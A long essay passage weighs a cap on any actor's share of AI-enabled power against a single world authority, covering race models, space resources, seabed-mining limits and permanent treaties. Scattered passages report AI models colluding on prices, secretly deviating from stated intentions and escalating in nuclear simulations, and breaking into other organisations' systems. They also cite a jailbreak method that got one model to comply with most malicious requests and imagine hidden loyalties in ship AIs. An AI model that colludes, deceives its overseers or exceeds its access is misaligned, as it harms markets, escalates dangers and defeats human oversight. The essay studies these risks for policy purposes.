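Many people who worry about concentrated power think the United States should widen its lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that whoever builds the most capable AI will shape the rules for it. It says democracies should be the ones to do this, partly because AI could let dictators rule without human enforcers. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models, and thinks these controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

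It also argues that a lead is good for safety, because in a close race companies would skip precautions and governments would hesitate to require them. As evidence that Chinese developers are less careful, it cites a government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that a clear lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners, and add that governments which suppress bad news are more prone to disasters like Chernobyl. They think democracies need to stay ahead in AI but don't need a monopoly on it.

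This is a strong objection to a cap that treats all governments alike. American voters and courts can restrain their own government to some extent, while a one-third limit would allow a dictatorship to hold as much as any democracy. The safety argument is less convincing. The laboratories whose models broke into other organisations' systems in July were American, and a lead allows time for caution only if the leader is willing to give up some of that lead. Anthropic would also gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

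Anthropic says a lead is necessary to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. This holds in the model up to a point, since a stronger power can demand a larger share. But a bigger lead also makes a leader less willing to accept a cap. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the crude rule used earlier, that would raise the United States' odds to 92%, and it would no longer accept a one-third share.

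The United States and other democracies could share a lead in AI. If a cap counted allies separately, the United States could hold a third and other democracies another third, and together they would still be far ahead of China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues already want the United States to build AI infrastructure with its allies because it can't build enough at home. The allies would need to build much more, though, since the European Union hosts less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute.

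The United States and China might still be unable to agree on terms. Friedman argues that Washington would be least likely to grant the things that would attract Beijing to Plan A, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Chinese leaders might also prefer weaker AI that they fully control to stronger AI under an international regime. In Forethought's model, some acceptable split always exists, but the model leaves out sovereignty and domestic control, which both governments may value more than a larger share. Friedman recommends starting with narrow, reversible commitments.

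The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed only on measures that don't change their relative power. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen in November they agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent praised this agreement and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

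## Would a world of capped powers be less safe than a single authority?

A share cap would keep the world multipolar, which some people think is more dangerous than a singleton, a single agency at the top that nobody can successfully challenge. Bostrom thinks the world is more likely than not to end up with a singleton, though he says it could be good, bad or neutral.

Critics of a cap often fail to separate three claims: that a cap would make the world less stable, that it would leave existing dangers in place, and that a single authority would remove those dangers. Someone can believe that a cap would do nothing about engineered plagues without believing that it would make them more likely or that a single authority would prevent them.

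### What could one authority prevent?

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each gains by going ahead. His examples include arms races, one group's seizure of a decisive technology, and competition that slowly changes which kinds of people and societies survive.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), adds dangers nobody has faced yet. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (good) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless states get much better at stopping small groups at home from causing it and at settling the most serious problems among themselves. He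 defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people. He calls the hypothesis an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would use such a bomb, 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would. Dividing power among states would not stop them. Bostrom's remedy is for everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, which software would monitor for signs of an attack. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Each country could run its own system, so a common authority would only have to make sure that none refused.

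His other dangers also differ in how much central authority they call for:

| Danger | What might stop it | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups can easily make weapons of mass destruction | Close policing in every country | A minimum standard that no state can refuse |
| Whoever attacks first wins | Inspected bans, or weapons that survive an attack | Authority over those weapons, or none |
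| Many people each do slight damage, as in a much worse version of global warming | Limits on the harmful activity | Authority over that activity |
| Rivals race to build unsafe technology | A common safety rule or speed limit | Authority over that technology |
| One group gains a decisive lead | An enforceable cap, or a singleton formed beforehand | Enough to enforce the cap |
| Competition rewards giving up what people value | Limits on growth and copying | Authority over much of the economy |

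Bostrom's argument in the 2019 paper is similarly narrow. It supports a power to settle very high-stakes problems and doesn't require states to cooperate on anything else. But he adds that one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would serve this purpose, and a share cap would rule out such a superpower.

The case for a broad authority rests mainly on the last row. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines digital workers whose owners copy them until their pay falls to the cost of running them. Workers that spend time on friendship or music lose out to those that don't, and the result could be a very rich society in which nobody can enjoy the wealth. A treaty banning one technology could not prevent this, but a singleton could by changing what competition rewards.

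A cap would limit how far the most ruthless competitor could get. Suppose ten actors start with equal shares, and one sacrifices everything else for growth and expands by 10% a year while the others manage 7%. It would reach a one-third cap after about 54 years and have to stop gaining share. By then, though, some of the others might have copied its methods to keep up.

People could also lose influence without anyone intending it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how the spread of AI through social systems could gradually undermine human agency, and lists competitive pressure among the factors that worsen every AI risk. A government might replace its officials with AI because a rival that had done so was making decisions faster. A single authority would not face that pressure, but it might still replace its officials because AI was cheaper, and its people could not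 move to a country that had kept human officials.

### Do more rivals make a race more dangerous?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster with n teams is

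1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. With μ at 1, the results are:

| Teams | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

A one-third cap should reduce enmity, because a winner that can't exceed a third is less of a threat to the losers. That could offset the danger of adding a third team to a two-way race, which the cap would require. In this model, three teams are safer than two bitter enemies if enmity among the three is below two thirds. Adding teams can even reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, since only unskilled teams take risks and an unskilled team is less likely to win against more rivals.

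In the model, a single authority seems safer because disasters come only from skimping on safety, and a team with no rivals would have no reason to skimp. A real monopoly could be careful and still make a mistake, with no competitor to point it out.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts, since Gan takes the 75% from AI Futures Project and fits the model to it. Either of two changes would reduce the 75% risk while keeping all three laboratories. A common rule on research would lower it to 6%. Without that rule, the risk would be 12% if arriving first no longer helped a laboratory win the commercial prize.

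However, the rule would leave each laboratory only 0.06% of its compute for this research and lengthen the dangerous period from 18 months to 69. If the rule could delay progress by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47%. A cap on compute would reduce the reward for arriving first only if it also kept the winner from taking most of the market.

Rivals may sometimes slow down without an authority forcing them to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. The firms race when this risk is low. When it is high, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by slowing down. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what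 each expects of the other.

The two models give opposite results on secrecy. With two bitter enemies and μ at 1, Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn each other's skill, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can only cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that sees its rival speeding up can respond. A cap with regular inspections seems closer to the second model.

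*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries, in which a smaller prize also makes restraint easier. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W is the size of the prize. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If two equal countries both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2. Racing is worth at most 0.85, even if it guarantees victory, so neither country would break the pause if W were below 0.3. A cap could lower W, but only if everyone believed it would still hold after someone had won.

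A cap might also make actors who are behind less reckless if it narrowed the gaps between competitors. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with people, players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to what their opponents had just done. However, a former leader might feel that the cap was making it fall behind. AI systems may not behave like these players. In a race game where an unsafe move gains 1.5 steps and a safe one gains 1, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) finds that leading language models follow more extreme policies than people do.

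### War and collusion among AI systems

A race can also end in an attack. Suppose a country would suffer 10 units of harm if it struck first and 100 if it were struck first. It should strike if it sees more than a 10% chance of being attacked. If each rival has a 5% chance of attacking, the country should wait when it has one or two rivals but strike when it has three, since the combined chance is then 14%. More powers therefore give each country more to fear, but they also make an attack less useful, because a country that disarmed one of two equal rivals would still face the other. The Cold War became more stable without a world authority. Bostrom notes that this happened by the mid-1960s, once both superpowers had weapons, such as missiles on submarines, that could survive a first strike.

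Leaders who take advice from AI might be quicker to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure. Time limits made a large difference, with GPT-5.2 winning none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one.

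A larger test found less readiness to use nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, in many versions, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, mostly as threats. The models were also inconsistent, and a model's five answers to the same question all agreed only 43% of the time.

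These results are a reason to keep such models away from launch decisions, though newer models may behave differently. They are weak evidence about caps, because Payne's crises always had two sides and nobody ran the same crises with three powers or under a common authority. A single authority would have no foreign rival, but it could take equally bad advice from a model about a rebellion.

The opposite worry is that AI systems will collude at other people's expense. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices for competing sellers. Two patient sellers, which gave weight to future profits, settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. If AI powers behaved like these sellers, a one-third cap with three equal holders would be among the riskiest arrangements,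 and a 20% cap, which requires at least five holders, would be much safer.

Using different AI models prevents collusion less reliably than having more competitors. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested cheap models from four companies in markets with four sellers, running each of 11 combinations 20 times. When all four sellers were Claude models, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly could have made. Gemini models captured 72%, DeepSeek models 24% and GPT models none. Mixed markets overall were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones, though the market with one model from each company was. Sellers in these experiments could see one another's prices, whereas AI powers can hide much of what they do, so secret deals among three powers might be harder to keep than these results suggest.

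### Is peace likeliest with one great power, two or many?

Scholars of international relations have argued about this since the 1960s. Kenneth Waltz preferred two powers, because each knows whom to watch and neither depends on allies that might drag it into a war. Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued in 1964 for more than two, because a country with five rivals can give each only a fifth of its attention on average, which leaves less for any single feud or arms race. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that a world with one leading power is most peaceful, since nobody can hope to challenge it. Nuno Monteiro replied in 2011 that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended, mostly against much weaker states.

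Scholars also disagree about whether a world of three powers would be stable. Three is the most stable number in Wagner's model, but Randall Schweller's *Deadly Imbalances* (1998) treats three-power systems as especially unstable because two powers can always join against the third. Power transition theorists, following A. F. K. Organski, think war is most likely when a challenger draws level with the leader, which a cap would be designed to bring about.

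We can't settle from history whether a world of capped powers would be less safe than a single authority. The modern world has had one long period with two superpowers, and both had nuclear weapons for nearly all of it, so nobody can tell how much of the peace between them was due to there being two powers and how much to the weapons. The years after 1991 are also a poor guide to a single authority, because the United States was far stronger than any other country but could not have disarmed Russia.

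A world government would not necessarily end large wars either. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864 killed at least 20 million people inside the Chinese empire. Bostrom defines a singleton as able to suppress internal threats, which excludes such a case. The claim that a singleton would bring peace is therefore partly true by definition, and it remains unclear whether any government that people could actually build would qualify.

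### What if the single authority goes wrong?

Bostrom himself makes much of the case against a singleton. When one state adopts a ruinous system today, other states may overtake or invade it, and its people can compare it with better-run countries and may emigrate. A world under a single bad government would have none of these remedies. A good singleton might preserve a variety of societies, but they would survive only as long as it chose to keep them.

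A cap only partly preserves these ways out. Three dictatorships with closed borders could each hold a third of the world's power. A cap would also weaken one of the corrections Bostrom lists, because a well-run country could outgrow a badly run one only until it reached its limit.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examines how a tyranny might last. Soviet and Chinese totalitarianism softened after new leaders replaced old ones, partly because the new leaders could see richer, freer countries abroad. A world government would have no such neighbours. Technology that extended a ruler's life could also postpone the succession, and an AI ruler might never need a successor. Caplan puts the chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting for a thousand more at 5%. That figure is little more than a guess, but his explanation of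 why earlier tyrannies changed is a good reason to keep several countries independent.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts a premise of the argument for stronger government, that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and he warns against relying too much on governance. Hadshar and Davidson consider a smaller version of the choice when they ask whether the West should merge its AI projects. A merger would end the race among Western companies, but it might alarm China into racing harder. In that case, putting part of the world under one authority would make the wider race worse, which is an objection to most realistic routes to a singleton.

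The answer depends largely on whether the risks recur. Suppose a capped world has a 0.1% chance each year of a war that ends civilisation. The chance of such a war is then about 10% over one century and 39% over five. Suppose also that a single authority has a 20% chance of being a permanent tyranny from its founding, and poses no other danger. It would be less safe than the capped world over one century but safer over five. However, a single authority that began well could still decay, or somebody could capture it, so it would have a yearly risk too. Nobody knows these figures, so the comparison gives little support for a confident answer either way.

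### Common rules for the worst dangers

Most of Bostrom's dangers call for authority over only one kind of activity, so a hybrid order could have common rules for those activities and leave other power divided. For example, no state could make engineered plagues, or train an AI system without passing agreed safety tests, but each would keep its own laws, army and economy. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a modest example of this approach, since nearly every country has joined it and accepted inspections without giving up much else. But such rules can be broken, as Syria showed when it joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons.

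Under a hybrid, nobody could opt out of the rules for a few dangers where, as defenders of a singleton argue, one refusal may be fatal. But whoever enforced those rules would not also control most of the world's compute or be able to stop people from living under a different government, as advocates of a cap want. Both sides would give something up, because states would have to admit inspectors to their most secret laboratories, and nobody would have the power to prevent competition from slowly eroding what people value.

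The rules would have to cover the activity that causes the danger. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan finds that such an agreement would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before by speeding up. A cap on each company's share of power wouldn't limit the speed of development either.

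People could also disagree about whether a strong hybrid was already a singleton. Bostrom's definition is broad enough to include a single moral code that everyone follows because followers treat each other better, if it guides the world's behaviour closely enough. A cap with a few rules about weapons would probably not qualify, but one with rules covering every technology anyone thought dangerous might, especially if the inspectors decided what was dangerous. Drafters could limit the rules' reach by naming the banned activities in the treaty and requiring a new agreement to add any others.

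That safeguard would slow the response to a new weapon, and there might be very little time to respond. Bostrom imagines a scientific discovery that the world has hours or days to contain, so any surveillance needed would have to exist already. He suggests building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused, but concedes that this could make oppression more likely. A hybrid order might reduce that danger by keeping each country's data at home and letting foreign inspectors test only whether the alarms work, though a government could still use the cameras to spy on its own people.

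## Would the cap hold once resources are taken in space?

A cap that counted only what actors hold on Earth would stop working if one of them built enough industry in space. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. People now use roughly 20 terawatts of power. An actor whose solar panels collected a billionth of the Sun's output would have about 19,000 times that. It could hold well under a third of the compute on Earth and still overpower everyone else.

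To outgrow the Earth's industry, an industry in space would need machines that build more machines out of lunar or asteroid material. Suppose it starts with a thousandth of the Earth's industrial capacity and doubles every year, while the Earth's capacity stays the same. It would match the Earth's after about ten years and be about a thousand times larger after twenty. Nobody has built machines like this, so the doubling time is a guess, but a longer one would only delay the result.

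The EA Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever first starts a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, has a good chance of a decisive strategic advantage. One commenter agrees and thinks this is probably only 10 to 35 years away. Another doubts that space adds much, because a country could outgrow all the others without leaving the Earth. The author replies that an early starter might shut rivals out of space, but isn't sure. The doubt is reasonable if there is no cap, but if a cap worked on Earth, space would become the obvious way around it.

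### Computing in orbit

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved SpaceX's plan for up to one million data centres in orbit. SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040, according to Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC deferred part of the application, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital* (2026). Because SpaceX has seven years to launch even the first satellite, the licence is weak evidence that it will launch all one million.

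Very little AI hardware is in orbit so far. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) mentions a test satellite carrying a single H100 and a Chinese constellation of 12 satellites that has run one of Alibaba's models. Google plans to fly satellites carrying its own chips in tight clusters. The attraction is energy, since a solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much as the same panel at a good site on the ground.

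The obstacle to putting data centres in orbit is the cost of launching them, which was about $1,500 a kilogram when Forethought wrote. Forethought estimates that orbital data centres would cost the same as those on Earth if launch costs fell to about $100 a kilogram, which SpaceX might achieve if each of its Starship rockets could fly ten times. Nobody could replace broken chips in orbit, so a satellite might lose 9% of its compute each year. Links between satellites are also too slow for the largest training runs, so orbital chips would mostly run models that have already been trained, though a cap would still have to count those chips.

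Forethought sketches a slow and a fast scenario. In the slow one, SpaceX puts about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit in 2031. Forecasters expect companies to build perhaps 100 gigawatts on Earth by 2030. In the fast one, orbit has up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. If one actor owned everything in orbit and a third of 100 gigawatts on the ground, its share would be 36% in the slow scenario and up to 67% in the fast one. An inspector who counted only data centers on the ground would record 33% in both.

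Forethought thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful fraction of compute before 2030 but could take much or even most of the new capacity during the 2030s. A commenter on Forethought's *Will We Put Data Centers in Space?* gives less than a 5% chance that costs fall to $100 or that Starship flies daily by 2032. Drafters don't have to settle this, because they could count orbital chips toward the cap from the start, which would take almost no effort while there are so few.

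Inspectors would find the satellites easily but couldn't board them, so they would have to check the chips before launch. Forethought worries that developers might exploit unclear jurisdiction in orbit. A cap could avoid most of that problem by counting each chip toward the share of whoever can direct its work, wherever the chip is.

### Who controls the way up?

SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, according to Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a podcast episode from November. The figure depends on Starship working and on rivals staying far behind. In the slow scenario, Starship makes 1,095 flights a year carrying 150 tonnes each, or about 164,000 tonnes in total. The American share would then be 99% only if the rest of the world could launch less than about 1,700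 tonnes a year.

China's planned Long March 9, which Forethought doesn't expect before 2030, is also designed to carry 150 tonnes. Twelve flights a year would push the American share below 99%. But a hundred flights would give China only about 8% of the total, so the United States would dominate even if the estimate were fairly inaccurate. Counting launch organisations would hide that dominance. The investment firm a16z counts 14 that launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, six of them Chinese and four American.

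Parrack and Davidson discuss whether the United States could use such a lead to lock rivals out of space. They also consider the interceptors it plans to put in orbit for its Golden Dome missile-defence programme, and whether dominance in space could undermine nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. A republican would still object, because other countries could reach orbit only with American permission.

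Rivals could respond by jamming, hacking, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. Jamming has had mixed results. Forethought's earlier report describes how Iran disrupted more than 80% of the data sent through SpaceX's Starlink satellites in 2026, before SpaceX cut the losses to around 10% in some areas. Shooting satellites down one at a time costs the attacker more than the defender, since each interceptor costs tens of millions of dollars and each satellite a few million. A cheaper method is to fill an orbit with debris. Most countries avoid this because it would wreck their own satellites too, but a country locked out of space would have none to lose. Strikes on launch sites would be attacks on American territory and could start a nuclear war.

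Launch capacity therefore probably needs its own limit, or a rule that launch companies must carry rivals' satellites on equal terms. The rule would be easier to accept, since SpaceX could keep its lead in rockets. But it would be hard to enforce, because SpaceX owns an AI laboratory, xAI, and would be tempted to find technical reasons to launch its own chips first. The American government already has a blunter tool in its site approvals, which allow Starship 145 launches a year, enough for only about half a gigawatt of orbital computing.

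### What space law permits

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, bans "national appropriation" of space by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It also lets every country explore and use space freely. No state can own the Moon, but the treaty doesn't specify how much of the Moon's ice or the Sun's light a state may use before that use counts as appropriation. A critic of a huge solar swarm could argue that taking nearly all the useful light is appropriation by use.

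Governments disagree about whether anyone can own material once it has been extracted in space. A 2015 US law lets citizens own what they extract from asteroids and other bodies. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. The comparison works for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but less well for an asteroid that a company dismantles completely, because nothing is left for anyone else to use.

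The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes much further. It declares the Moon and every other body in the solar system except Earth the common heritage of mankind, and commits its parties to set up an international regime for sharing the benefits once mining becomes feasible. Fewer than 20 countries have joined, and the United States, Russia and China have not. The American-led Artemis Accords of 2020 take the opposite view, that extracting resources isn't inherently appropriation. The Accords aren't binding, but they had 59 signatories by October 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2025). They also provide for "safety zones" around each operation. The zones are supposed to be temporary and respect free access, but whoever first reaches a scarce patch of ice might in practice keep it.

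President Trump restated the American position on 3 November 2026 in The White House's *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (2026), which Cowing (2026) reprints in *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation*. He proclaims that the solar system and everything beyond it "are the province of all humans" and declares them open to exploration, development, use and permanent settlement by Americans, consistent with American law and the country's international obligations. The declaration claims no territory, but its preamble promises "American space superiority for all eternity", which is close to the opposite of a share cap.

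*Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* (Smith, 2026) points out that the declaration provides no money and gives no agency any instructions. Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council's staff in Trump's first term, told Smith that the wording fits the 1967 treaty but doesn't make space a global commons in law. This matters for drafting a cap because limiting each country's share of something is easier to justify if everyone owns it jointly.

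### Limits on seabed miners

The closest legal precedent for a share cap in space is a rule on seabed mining. Under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, the International Seabed Authority licenses mining beyond national waters, and Article 6 of Annex III limits how much of that seabed one state's miners can take. The article sets two tests, both for mining metal-rich nodules in areas that the Authority hasn't reserved.

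The local test applies within a circle of 400,000 square kilometres around a proposed site. The state's existing areas there and the new site may not together exceed 30% of the circle, or 120,000 square kilometres. A state that already has 75,000 square kilometres there could add up to 45,000. Under the global test, a state cannot get more once it holds 2% of all the seabed that is neither reserved nor closed to mining. Fifty states with 2% each would hold all of that seabed.

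Using both tests is a good idea for space because an actor could hold a tiny fraction of the Moon's surface and still control most of the ice near its south pole, which a global limit alone would miss. The rules also divide a consortium's joint site among the sponsoring states in proportion. An applicant must propose a site big enough for two mines and split it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then picks one half to reserve for developing countries or its own mining company, which gives the applicant a strong reason to divide the site fairly.

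The precedent also has serious gaps. The Authority may waive the tests if it decides that no monopoly would result. The limits apply to states, so a company could spread its holdings among subsidiaries sponsored by different states. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has worked through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, though in reserved areas that the tests don't cover. In 2025 it asked the United States, which never joined the convention, for permission to mine the international seabed under American law. Nobody had started commercial mining under the Authority's rules by then, so the limits had never had to restrain anyone earning money from it.

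### Ways to extend a cap

| Scheme | What each actor gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access | The right to use anything not yet taken | The fastest builder takes most of it |
| Allotted regions | An orbit, asteroid group or sector of space | Values are uncertain, and each holder rules its region alone |
| Auctioned permits | Whatever it can afford | The richest buy the most unless each buyer has a limit |
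| Share of captured energy | Up to, say, a third of all the sunlight anyone collects | Someone has to keep measuring |

Present law roughly provides equal access, which does nothing to keep shares even. A cap on captured energy comes closest to limiting power, because all machines need energy. Inspectors could check compliance from far away, since nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat that infrared telescopes can detect. An actor exceeding the cap might, however, beam its heat away from the telescopes. The cap also would not account for differences in how efficiently actors use energy, just as a compute cap does not account for better algorithms.

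AI Futures Project classes its space governance supplement to Plan A as speculative. According to *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a critique on LessWrong, the scheme would give many people claims on space resources and let them sell those claims. The supplement considers making people wait before they can sell, and releasing the resources in stages, with 10% divided now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. In Plan A's epilogue, rich people end up buying other people's galaxies.

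The critic compares this to Russia after communism, where ordinary people sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few owners took control. The critic would ban sales of these claims. A less drastic rule would allow sales but limit how much any one buyer may hold. Either rule would have to address a commenter's objection that people could clone themselves to collect more claims. The critic suggests counting clones as one person, much as a cap on Earth might have to count copies of one AI model as one actor.

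The critic's other idea is to allocate only the space within 1,000 light-years now and leave further shells of the same thickness for later. Early mistakes would then matter less than one might expect. Because our galaxy is a fairly flat disc, the first ten shells together would hold roughly 100 times as much as the first, so a monopoly on the first shell would amount to only about 1% of their total.

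### Enforcement at a distance

All these schemes need someone to notice a breach and respond, and no signal travels faster than light.

| Place | One-way light time from Earth | Soonest a reply can arrive after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Neptune | About 4 hours | About 8 hours |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
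| Far edge of the Milky Way | Roughly 75,000 years | Roughly 150,000 years |

Inside the solar system, the main obstacle to enforcing a cap is slow ships, since messages travel fast enough. With present rockets, a trip to Mars takes about seven months and is practical only every 26 months. If inspectors discovered a breach just after a launch window closed, help might not arrive for almost three years. By then, a Martian settlement's industry would be nearly seven times as large if it doubled every year. Remote penalties would work better. If the settlement's chips needed a regular code from Earth, other actors could withhold it within the hour, but this would work only until the settlement learned to make its own chips.

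Even that fails between stars. Suppose a settlement at Proxima Centauri breaks the cap. Earth finds out 4.2 years later and sends a fleet at a tenth of the speed of light, which takes another 42 years to arrive. If the settlement's industry doubles every five years, it will be about 640 times as large by then. Stopping the codes would take at least eight and a half years to have any effect, and a settlement that can build an industry can presumably build its own chips.

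Any means of enforcing a rule on distant settlements would therefore have to be sent with them. Senders could build the rule into the AI systems that run the ships, and inspectors from rival powers could examine those systems before departure. If the inspectors missed a hidden loyalty, no one could correct it once the ships were far away. Several actors could also send settlements to each star, so that they can restrain one another locally. This is a reason not to allot each actor its own region, where its settlements would be far from anyone able to resist them.

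There may be time to agree on such rules. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that agreement might be most feasible on questions that aren't urgent, like settling beyond the solar system. Governments would be bargaining over things none of them can yet reach. In a reply to a critic of Plan A's epilogue, one of its writers would mostly leave the hardest problems of that period to AI systems. The writer agrees, though, that making AI wise enough for this may be very difficult.

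Deudney's theory of mutual restraint depends on powers being close enough to check one another, and in *Dark Skies* (2020) he argues that people should not colonise space, at least for a very long time. He expects settlements to grow apart from the Earth and from each other, with no authority over them and many reasons to fight. Anyone able to steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. He would keep the uses of space that serve people on Earth and strengthen arms control.

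An agreement to stay on Earth would have to bind everyone, since a single actor that left could claim whatever the others had given up. But it would be much easier to enforce than a cap on distant settlements, because every expedition still has to leave Earth on a large rocket that other countries can see and could stop before launch.

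## Can a limit be made permanent, and should it be?

A rule can be permanent in four senses: it has no expiry date, nobody may withdraw from it, nobody may lawfully amend it, or nobody is able to undo it. Drafters can get the first three by writing them into the text. No law has ever had the fourth, though advanced AI might make it possible.

### What lawyers have tried

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But a member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a nuclear bomb three years later, although nearly every other member has stayed.

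A treaty can also leave out the right to withdraw. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no withdrawal clause, and when North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the United Nations replied that North Korea needed every other party's consent. North Korea later resumed filing reports, but its people gained no noticeable civil rights. Some lawmakers think the right to leave is worth protecting. Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law*, lets the federal government and the states agree on common rules for their computer systems, but forbids them to rule out withdrawing from those agreements.

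Two thirds of both chambers can amend most of Germany's Basic Law, but no majority may change principles such as human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states. Its drafters remembered how the Nazis had used an apparently legal act to abolish the old constitutional order in 1933. One of them, Thomas Dehler, wanted the clause to deny another dictatorship the appearance of legality, though he didn't expect it to prevent one.

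Politicians have found ways around constitutional clauses that were meant to be unamendable. Portugal's 1976 constitution made collective ownership of the main means of production unamendable. After the country joined the European Communities, its politicians amended the list of unamendable provisions. Albania made its republican form of government unamendable in 1925. Three years later the president declared himself king, and his new constitution made the monarchy unamendable instead.

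Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to a single term and forbade anyone to change that limit. People who promoted re-election could lose their citizenship or go to prison. In 2009 the army removed President Manuel Zelaya, who had allegedly tried to call an assembly to alter the limit. In 2015 the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber set the limit aside. According to *Marsteintredet on Honduras*, the judges reasoned that the ban on promoting re-election violated free speech and that the limit itself seemed contrary to human rights treaties. Landau and Sheppard (2015), in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, point out that the limit had by then become an obstacle to the political forces behind Zelaya's removal. Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019), in *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?*,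 expect courts in other countries to strike down parts of their own original constitutions too. Whoever interprets a permanent cap on AI-enabled power could likewise remove it without amending the text.

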